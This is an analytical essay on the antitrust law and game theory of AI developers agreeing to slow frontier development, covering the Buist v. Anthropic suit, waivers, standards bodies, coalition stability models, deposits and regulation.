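Informal guidance has mostly lapsed. Guidelines that the government withdrew in December 2024 had offered joint research some assurance if at least three independent efforts remained outside it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic collaborated, only two of the five main American developers, Meta and xAI, would remain outside. The agencies asked for views on new guidelines in 2026, and according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, the International Center for Law & Economics suggested protecting research collaborations with a market share of up to 25 per cent. A collaboration among the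 leading developers would probably exceed that limit.

### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The case shows that the Commission will treat an agreement to limit engineering as a cartel, though AI developers would be holding back a possible danger rather than a safety improvement.

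European law has a broader exception than American law. An agreement that restricts competition can be lawful if it brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. Developers could cite that decision for a rule that removes only the least safe models. A general slowdown by all the leading companies would be less likely to meet the requirement that substantial competition remain.

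The Commission's guidelines also treat a technical standard as normally harmless if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, access is fair and nobody has to comply. A standards body that punishes members for breaking its standard fails the last condition and loses that assurance. It would also need the kind of objective criteria that UEFA and FIFA lacked in the Super League case.

### Buist v. Anthropic

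On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI) in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which will leave those customers with less for their money. They are asking for triple damages and an injunction.

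The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and his rivals' endorsements as the acceptance. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption from competition law. The next day Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

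The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several laboratories, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The statement is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because the signatories were asking the government to act, and American courts generally protect joint lobbying.

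The plaintiffs argue that competition laws "do not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), which is the principle of the *Engineers* case. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to the companies asking for regulation.

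The plaintiffs have difficulty showing that anybody agreed to anything definite. A court can infer an agreement without a signed contract. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred one among film distributors who had all received the same letter from a cinema chain, knew that the others had received it, and then imposed the restrictions it requested. In this case, Altman's clearest promise in September was to admit embedded evaluators, which slows nobody down very much, and no defendant announced a date or a limit that all four would observe. Since 2007 plaintiffs have also had to do more than show that competitors behaved alike.

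The subscribers must also show that they lost something. OpenAI had begun pausing its training in August, before the essay, and had its own reasons to pause after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic and Google kept releasing models that autumn. A judge would have to compare those models with the ones subscribers would otherwise have had.

Amodei's request for a waiver could help either side. According to Stan, the complaint treats it as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. The companies can reply that if Amodei was asking for permission to make an agreement, they had probably not made it yet.

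SpaceXAI tried to split its part from the case and send it to arbitration, which would have suited the company because it would have faced its own customers outside a public court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to allow the split (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits by early December.

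Other plaintiffs want the opposite. In November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued the same four companies and Meta under California law, asking a court to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the groups also say no industry has a right to regulate itself when its products are this dangerous. The companies could in principle satisfy both sets of plaintiffs by slowing down under a court order, because that would not require an agreement with one another.

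### Does safety work need a waiver?

Amodei wrote that the government could help by mediating talks among developers. Failing that, he wanted it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane replied that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today.

Amodei and Lehane may have been talking about different things. Miller (2026) describes Amodei as asking for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Lehane was defending work on safety in general, when the three companies were planning a standards body. Each man is probably right about his own subject under existing law, because companies can write testing standards together without an exemption, but a joint limit on pace would be very risky without one.

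In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the request as a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Whatever the companies' motives, there is good reason to be wary of antitrust exemptions, because they can be hard to remove. Baseball's dates from 1922, and the Supreme Court has left most of it in place despite calling it an anomaly.

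A waiver's protection also depends on who grants it. The Justice Department can write to companies that it does not intend to sue them, but the letter would not stop the four subscribers or a state attorney general from suing. A president's signature on the White House Accord would not stop them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that only a procedure set by Congress could have protected them.

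The Defense Production Act provides one such procedure. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives participants a legal defence against competition claims. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would work, and federal officials attend the meetings. The government used the procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It might also cover a pacing agreement, but only if the president wanted one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Trump as calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

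### Safety rules that shut out smaller rivals

A safety rule can restrict competition even if no developer slows down. *The “Safety” Cartel*, whose author is unnamed, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model meets it. It cites Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members received exclusive access to a preview of the model, and an article in ProMarket argued that this exclusivity might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act.

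Companies can capture a safety standard by packing the vote on it. In 1980, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires learned that a private fire-safety association might approve plastic tubing in its model code, which many governments adopted as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying and upheld the verdict for a plastics manufacturer. Plastic tubing may have had real safety problems, but the association's experts had not decided the vote.

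A rule can also burden small companies without anyone intending it to. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while one with $100 million pays 20 per cent. A standards body could reduce that burden by applying its most expensive tests only to the most capable models. It could also let smaller companies appeal decisions to people who don't work for any member.

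Foreign developers have a similar complaint. Tom's Hardware quotes China Daily, a state newspaper, as calling the proposed pact a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Complaints about exclusion can also be self-interested. Cohere and Meta have both objected to rules led by the three companies, and both would save money under lighter rules.

### From safest to riskiest

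Courts have not ruled on most of these arrangements for AI, so the order of the table's middle rows is a matter of judgement.

| Arrangement among developers | Legal risk in the United States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each sets and publishes its own limits | Very low | There is no agreement |
| All ask the government for a law | Very low | Courts protect lobbying |
| Joint safety research and warnings about flaws | Low | Judges weigh the effects, and the 1984 law helps |
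| An open, voluntary testing standard | Low to moderate | It helps buyers, but the founders may tilt it |
| A shared auditor and penalties for skipping tests | Moderate | The penalties limit how members compete |
| Expulsion from a body that rivals need to join | Moderate to high | It can shut a company out of the market |
| A capability checkpoint that halts development | High | It may work as a limit on output |
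| A joint refusal to deal with unsafe companies | High | It resembles the dress designers' boycott |
| A joint waiting period, computing cap or pause | Very high | Competitors agree to produce less |
| An agreement on prices or customers | Illegal automatically | No justification counts |

Alder's contract is near the bottom because it requires a joint 60-day wait. If a judge found the contract illegal, a court would probably refuse to enforce an award under it. Birch and Cedar would then lose their backstop and face lawsuits themselves.

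The three companies could lower the risk if each set its own wait, announced it and hired an evaluator to check it. Regulators could then act against a company that misled the public about its wait. But Birch could not take Alder to arbitration for cutting its wait short, and Alder could change its policy with a new announcement. The companies would also have to decide separately. If their executives had first agreed by telephone to announce the same 60 days, the subscribers' lawyers would have the evidence that is missing from *Buist*.

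## When does enforcement fail because members are few and can leave?

A contract or a standards body binds a developer more firmly than its own announcement, but the developer can still refuse to join, resign, or let the contract expire. Because there are only about five leading American developers, each exit removes a large part of the group.

### Why small groups have an advantage

People usually cooperate more easily in small groups. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a member of a small group receives a larger share of the benefit from its own effort. If five equal companies share a reputation, a company that spends money to protect it receives a fifth of the benefit. In a group of 50, it would receive 2 per cent. Bargaining is also simpler, because five companies form 10 pairs, while 50 companies form 1,225.

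George Stigler's article *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) explains why a small group detects cheating more easily. Sellers who have agreed on a price seldom see a rival's secret discount, but they notice when customers they expected to keep go elsewhere. When there are few sellers, a discount large enough to be worth giving takes a noticeable number of customers from each of the others, but when there are many, each loses so few that it could be bad luck. AI developers can rely less on this evidence, because a company that skips a safety test may not gain customers from doing so for months.

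Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, studied the growth of a trading community. His traders gain more from dealing with distant partners, but they meet their neighbours more often, and news of cheating travels mainly among neighbours. Traders stay honest with everyone without outside enforcement only if the community is small enough. Once it grows past that size, the distance over which they trade honestly is likely to shrink, and paying for outside enforcement becomes worthwhile only when the community is large. The American developers are neighbours in this sense, because staff move between them and gossip travels fast. A group that also included Chinese developers would be a much larger community.

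*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) accepts that a few laboratories can easily identify partners and observe breaches, but argues that the costs of setting up each deal make direct cooperation unprofitable at present. Each deal needs terms for sharing intellectual property, legal drafting that reveals no secrets before signing, and a way to verify compliance.

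### Five developers, of whom three stay

The economist Scott Barrett analyzed how many members an agreement can keep when nobody can force them to stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that treaties of this kind can do little when many countries share a resource. His *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) has a simpler version of the analysis, which is easy to adapt to five AI developers.

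Suppose a developer that restrains itself, for example by waiting before using a new model for research, loses progress worth 8 a year. Its restraint also makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 3 a year to every developer, including those that don't restrain themselves. If only one developer restrains itself, it loses 8 and gains 3, for a net loss of 5. If all five do, each loses 8 and gains five times 3, or 15, for a net gain of 7.

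If one of them leaves while the other four continue, it still gets a benefit of 12 from their restraint and gives up nothing. Since 12 is more than 7, it does better to leave. The four that remain get 12 − 8, or 4 each.

| Developers in the agreement | What they do | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Restrain themselves | 7 | There are none |
| 4 | Restrain themselves | 4 | 12 |
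| 3 | Restrain themselves | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | Give up, because restraint would leave them with −2 | 0 | 0 |

A second developer has the same reason to leave, because it would get 9 outside instead of 4 inside. Departures stop at three members. If one of the three left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would give up, and the leaver would get nothing instead of the 1 it gets by staying. Neither outsider has a reason to rejoin, because it would get 4 as the fourth member instead of 9 outside.

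Economists call an agreement internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. They took this test from the study of price-fixing cartels (*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, 2026). The group of three passes both parts. With this group, the five developers gain a total of 21, most of which goes to the two outsiders. They would gain 35 if all five took part. Each developer therefore wants an agreement to exist but would prefer others to sign it. The size of the stable group depends on the costs and benefits assumed, so it is a coincidence that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also a group of three.

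A club benefit, which only members receive, can keep all five developers from leaving. A developer that leaves saves the 8 that restraint costs it and loses the 3 that its own restraint was worth to it, so it gains 5 as long as the others keep restraining themselves. If membership brings something else worth at least 5 a year, a developer no longer gains by leaving. That benefit could be early warnings about attacks or a certificate that customers demand. Safer AI does not qualify, because outsiders benefit from it too.

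### Cheaper restraint can attract fewer members

One might expect more developers to join if restraint were cheaper. In this model the opposite happens:

| Cost of restraint | Each gets if all five take part | Members that stay | Total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 2 | 22 out of a possible 55 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 21 out of a possible 35 |
| 13 | 2 | 5 | 10 out of a possible 10 |

When each developer loses 13 by exercising restraint, four developers would not continue without a fifth, because each would gain only 12 in return. Each member knows that its departure would end the agreement, so all five stay. When each loses only 4, restraint is worthwhile for two developers on their own, so the other three can leave without ending the agreement. Barrett concludes that an agreement keeps a large membership only when the total gain from cooperating is small.

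Developers are not identical, although the model assumes they are. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) uses a related model in which countries differ in population. A country gains by joining only if the other members' combined population is at most twice its own. If populations are equal, the largest stable group is again three. If we replace population with how much a developer would lose from an accident, a developer with a stake of 10 would join partners whose stakes total up to 20, but one with a stake of 2 would stay out if its partners' stakes totaled more than 4. The developers with the least to lose are therefore the hardest to recruit, and their models may also need the most monitoring.

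Barrett also assumes that countries keep the agreements they sign, but this makes little difference to his result because the difficulty is getting them to sign. He points out that companies, unlike countries, can make contracts that a court will enforce, as long as their cooperation is legal. A three-year contract could stop a developer from leaving in the second year, but the developer would still have to choose to sign it.

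### Threats that also hurt the other members

The other four developers could try to hold the group together by threatening to abandon restraint for good if anyone leaves. A developer that left would then get 12 for one year and nothing afterwards, instead of 7 every year. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency, sets out a formula for treaties that gives the minimum patience needed for this threat to work. It divides the gain from cheating, 12 − 7, by the difference between the payoffs from cheating and from having no agreement, 12 − 0, which gives about 0.42. A developer does better to stay if δ, the weight it gives the next year, is above 0.42, and most companies are far more patient than that.

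But to carry out the threat, the four would have to end their restraint, which would reduce what each of them gets from 4 to 0. The developer that left could then propose that everyone start again, and they would all gain by agreeing. A developer that expects the others to agree has little reason to comply in the first place. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) summarises the principle that players will not carry out a punishment that hurts all of them.

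Barrett looks for a punishment that members would want to carry out. In his version, the offender makes amends by restraining itself for a time while the others do not. Each of the others then gets 3, the value of the offender's restraint. With three members, they prefer this to having everyone resume restraint at once, which would give them only 1 each. With four members, resuming at once would give them 4 each, and with five it would give them 7, so they would rather forgive. Three is again the largest group that can believably threaten to punish.

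Expulsion works even worse for a rule of this kind, because it frees the offender from the rule. An expelled diamond dealer loses the chance to trade, but a developer expelled from an agreement on restraint sees its payoff rise from 7 to 12, while the payoff of each of the other four falls from 7 to 4. The four remaining members lose 12 in total, and the offender gains 5. A better penalty would keep the developer bound by the rule and take away a benefit of membership, but that requires a contract that survives the dispute.

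Members may also depend on the offender commercially. Google, which supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, would lose money if a penalty slowed Anthropic's growth. Anthropic would also find it awkward to vote to penalize Google, whose chips it uses. And because the developers share a reputation, all of them might lose customers if they announced that one of them had lost control of a model. Members would therefore be more comfortable with a quiet warning.

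### A race that may soon be decided

Most penalties a private body can impose take effect over years, so they deter a company only if it expects those years to matter to it.

In the first worked example of the enforcement condition, δ was 0.9 and the expected loss from cheating was 13.5, more than the gain of 10. If δ falls to 0.8, with rivals still catching half of all breaches and the same loss of 3 a period, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 / 0.2, or 6. That is less than the gain, so the developer cheats. With these numbers, the threat deters cheating only if δ is above about 0.87.

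A small change in expectations can push δ that low. If a developer with a δ of 0.9 comes to believe there is a one-in-nine chance each period that somebody will win the race outright before the next one, it gives the next period a weight of 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. To restore compliance, the other developers would have to catch five breaches in six, or raise the loss from 3 to 5 a period.

Enforcement would be even harder if everyone knew which round would be the last. Nobody could punish a breach in that round, so every developer would cheat in it. A developer that expected this would have nothing to lose by cheating one round earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race that ends when a team completes a fixed number of steps. A team that ignores safety may be found out, and its products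 then earn nothing, but that threat would do little to deter a team one step from the finish.

People disagree about whether the real race has a finish. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that today's AI cannot build its own successors without people but may be able to in the near future. A company that believed it was close to that point might not care about a penalty in 2029. But leads have so far been short, and customers have switched developers whenever a better model appeared. If that continues, every developer will need its rivals' goodwill for years, and δ will stay high. Whether a developer complies depends on whether it believes the race has a finish, and the leading company has the most reason to think it will win.

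### What models of the race add

Economists and philosophers have modelled AI races for more than a decade. Their early models include no enforcement and show how strong a temptation a private body would have to overcome.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Safety runs from 0, which makes a disaster certain, to 1, which makes it impossible. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

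Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. The leader can set its safety as high as 0.4 without being overtaken. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of almost 0.2. If it accepts defeat, it has a 40 per cent chance of a safe world worth 0.5 to it, which also comes to 0.2, so it has no reason to cut further. If the leader chose more safety than 0.4, the second team would undercut it. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, that leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

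More teams make this worse because the best two are likely to be closer together. If a newcomer cuts the lead to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Reducing enmity (e) to 0.2 would let the leader be completely safe with its original lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to one way of reducing enmity, a promise made in advance to share very large profits. A team that will receive part of the prize anyway has less reason to take risks for it. But the promise would have to bind the winner once it was enormously rich, when enforcement would be hardest.

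Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger, because teams that know they are close cut more corners. This seems to count against embedded evaluators and shared test results, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to what a rival does later. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any moment, and secrecy increases the danger. A company that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking an informal truce more attractive.

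Fudenberg and Koh asked when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without any government. Safety research in their model advances at a steady rate. When the more capable company gets ahead of it, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

- If it is low, both companies race.
- In a middle range, they may either race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do.
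- If it is high, slowing down together is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

Faster safety research and more patient companies make restraint easier to sustain. A private body could do the most with the fewest powers in the middle range. It would not need to impose a penalty if it could convince each developer that the others were slowing down. But the companies in this model count only their own losses, so an accident that killed thousands of people and left the developers in business would not restrain them.

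In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much difference a common rule could make. He models three laboratories moving from AI that automates engineers' work to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an invented scenario by the AI Futures Project.

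Gan's comparison between rules depends less on those exact figures. When one laboratory alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. Small cuts also achieve little. A laboratory that halves the share of computing power it gives to research, from 50 to 25 per cent, arrives after 22 months instead of 18, because its total computing power keeps growing. The White House Accord does not slow the race in this model, since it sets no limit on speed. The laboratories in his model cannot punish one another, so he may understate what they could achieve through repeated dealings.

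### Leaving, complaining and weakening the rule

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between leaving an organisation that is going wrong (exit) and staying to complain (voice). A complaint carries more weight if the member could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality often go first. If the most demanding parents move their children out of a failing school, the head teacher hears fewer complaints and the school may get worse.

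Something similar has happened in AI. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recalls that Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-focused alternative. This left OpenAI without some of its most determined internal critics and added another competitor to the industry.

In a standards body, the threat to leave would help careless members more than careful ones. A careless developer saves money by resigning over rules it finds too strict, while a careful one that resigns because the rules are too weak still pays for its own precautions. The other members therefore have good reason to offer a careless member a weaker rule so that it stays.

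In the five-developer model, suppose that membership is worth only 4 a year, less than the 5 needed to keep everyone in. The members could relax the rule by a fifth, so that each member's restraint costs it 6.4 and gives every developer 2.4. Leaving would then save only 4, no more than membership is worth, so everybody would stay. The group would, however, give up a fifth of the safety. Barrett recounts a similar argument by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who think countries comply with most treaties because they avoid signing demanding ones. If every signatory kept to the White House Accord, that might likewise show only that it required very little.

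When one developer gives up restraint, that can also lead the others to give it up. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their caution depend on what rivals do. Suppose there are five developers. The first shows restraint only if all four others do, the second needs at least three others, the third two and the fourth one, while the fifth shows restraint whatever the others do. If the fifth changes its mind, the first sees only three restrained rivals and gives up its own restraint. The second then sees only two and does the same, followed by the third and the fourth, until none of the five shows restraint.

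A developer that foresaw this collapse would have a strong reason not to start it, but a false rumour that one company had broken the rule could set it off by accident.

### Developers in China and developers of open models

An agreement among American companies leaves out their Chinese rivals. In one essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also writes that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If an agreement set its members back three months each year and Chinese developers kept their present speed, a six-month lead would disappear in two years.

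Chinese developers might slow down too, if they rely on copying what American developers have already shown to be possible. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially at advancing the frontier rather than catching up. If he is right, American developers have more room for caution than they admit. Nobody has measured this well, and each developer has a commercial reason to describe the Chinese threat in whatever way suits its plans.

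Fudenberg and Koh describe a slower outcome under mutual restraint, in which a leader that has gone too far ahead of safety research stops and waits while its rival keeps racing until it draws level. Two American companies might accept that, but the American government is unlikely to let China catch up, because it has said that it wants to stay ahead.

Chinese state media have treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The Global Times accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. According to InfoCom, Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres from China. He argues that a longer lead would let American companies be more careful. The same measures give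 Chinese developers less reason to join an agreement, so he is in effect relying on keeping them behind.

He does see some room for agreement between the two governments. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his options from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then joint testing of models before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The ban would cover uses that neither government wants, so neither would gain much by cheating.

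Developers of open models, whether Chinese or American, create a different problem because nobody can exclude the users of a published model from anything. Suppose the five main developers agree not to sell a model that can break into company networks, and an open model with the same ability appears nine months later. The agreement has given companies nine months to repair their software. That may well be worthwhile, but each member will also have lost customers to the open model and will have more to gain from leaving the agreement.

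Openness could in principle reduce the pressure to race. Gan calculates that if every laboratory published its research findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together, because none could get ahead. He adds that real releases are delayed, that laboratories keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Companies that release a model's weights months after training it, and keep their methods secret, help competitors catch up but still have a reason to hurry.

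### Deposits

A developer could put down a deposit that it would lose if it broke the rule. This helps most when developers give little weight to future losses. In the example with δ at 0.8, the gain from cheating was 10 and the expected loss was 6, a gap of 4. If rivals catch half of all breaches and the developer loses its deposit one period later, each unit of deposit adds 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, to the expected loss, so a deposit of 10 closes the gap.

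Deposits can also discourage resignation. In the five-developer model, leaving saves a member 5 a year. With δ at 0.8, the savings over a three-year contract are worth 5 + 4 + 3.2, or 12.2, so a deposit larger than this would keep a member in. With δ at 0.9, the deposit would have to exceed about 13.6. A company that expects the race to end soon cares less about future penalties, but a deposit can still deter it from leaving because it has already paid the money.

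A neutral party would have to hold the deposits. It should give forfeited deposits to independent safety research, because members would profit from accusing one another if they received the money. Setting the size of the deposit is harder. It has to match what early access to a new model is worth, which might be billions of dollars, and a developer that believed it was about to win would give up almost any sum. Courts are also reluctant to enforce penalties, which limits how large the deposit can be.

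Above all, a deposit binds only the developers that have paid it. If four developers sign and pay, the fifth still gets 12 by staying out.

### Agreements that need everyone

A minimum-participation clause deals with refusal to join. The five developers could agree that the contract takes effect only when all of them have signed and lapses if any of them leaves. A developer that refused would then get nothing instead of 12, so in the model it signs.

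FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which the United States, Russia, Japan and the United Kingdom, on behalf of Canada, signed in 1911 after hunters had nearly wiped out the seals. The treaty banned hunting at sea and let officials of each country board and search the others' ships. If the members could not agree on how to remedy a breach, any one of them could give notice, and the whole treaty would end nine months later. All four would then have lost, because hunters would have gone back to killing seals without limit. Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, also gave Canada and Japan a share of the skins, so the countries that gave up most had a reason to stay.

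FAO considers that treaty a success, and it had about as many members, four, as there are leading AI developers. But sealing differed from AI development in that inspectors could see a ship hunting seals, and the hunters could not expect to win the competition permanently. Treaties on locust control in Asia and Africa have a milder clause, under which they normally end if membership falls below three.

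The clause has the same problem as the threat to abandon restraint. If one of the five developers refuses, the others can get 4 each by going ahead without it and nothing by sticking to the clause. A developer that expects them to go ahead will hold out. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, and suggests that the clauses mainly help countries coordinate rather than deter them from staying out. Requiring all five would also give each a veto. Meta, which has opposed the planned Standards Authority, could block an agreement simply by not joining.

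A clause requiring three or four members would avoid the veto and let a smaller group start. It would work best with deposits, because the clause assures each developer that it will not pay alone, and the deposit keeps it from leaving once the others have paid.

### Suppliers and the law

Suppliers can put developers that stay out at a disadvantage, which neither a deposit nor a clause can do. In the model, all five developers would join if a chip maker or cloud company gave members an advantage worth 5 a year. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, used this approach. Members stopped trading with non-members in the chemicals it restricted, and a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs.

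The protocol is weaker evidence for the method than its almost universal membership suggests. FAO reports a 1988 US government estimate that the United States would gain $1,373 billion by cutting these chemicals even if no other country did, at a cost of $21 billion. A country that expects such a gain has reason to act without being threatened. AI developers do not usually see their own restraint as worth 65 times its cost. Chip makers and cloud companies would also have to impose the condition on their best customers, and if they did so jointly, they would risk being treated in law as taking part in a boycott.

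A law would change the choice more directly. In the five-developer model, refusing restraint saves a company 5 a year. If a regulator catches half of the companies that refuse, a yearly fine of more than 10 makes refusal unprofitable, even for companies that never signed an agreement. A law also removes the worry that a rival will leave, so a developer willing to be careful if the others are can go ahead. And because a legislature would set the limit, the companies would not need their own agreement, which might break competition law.

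Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that monitoring works without the threat of heavy government fines that bank supervisors can rely on. He expects AI companies to revise voluntary arrangements whenever the arrangements get in their way. He also thinks evaluators who earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. Amodei's essay of 30 November addresses part of this criticism, since in it he asks Congress to bind his own company along with the rest.

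It is unclear how soon Congress might act. Trump has resisted a slowdown, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An American law would apply to Meta and xAI, the companies best placed to undermine a private agreement today. It would affect a laboratory in Beijing only through the chips and computing services the laboratory buys from companies under American control.
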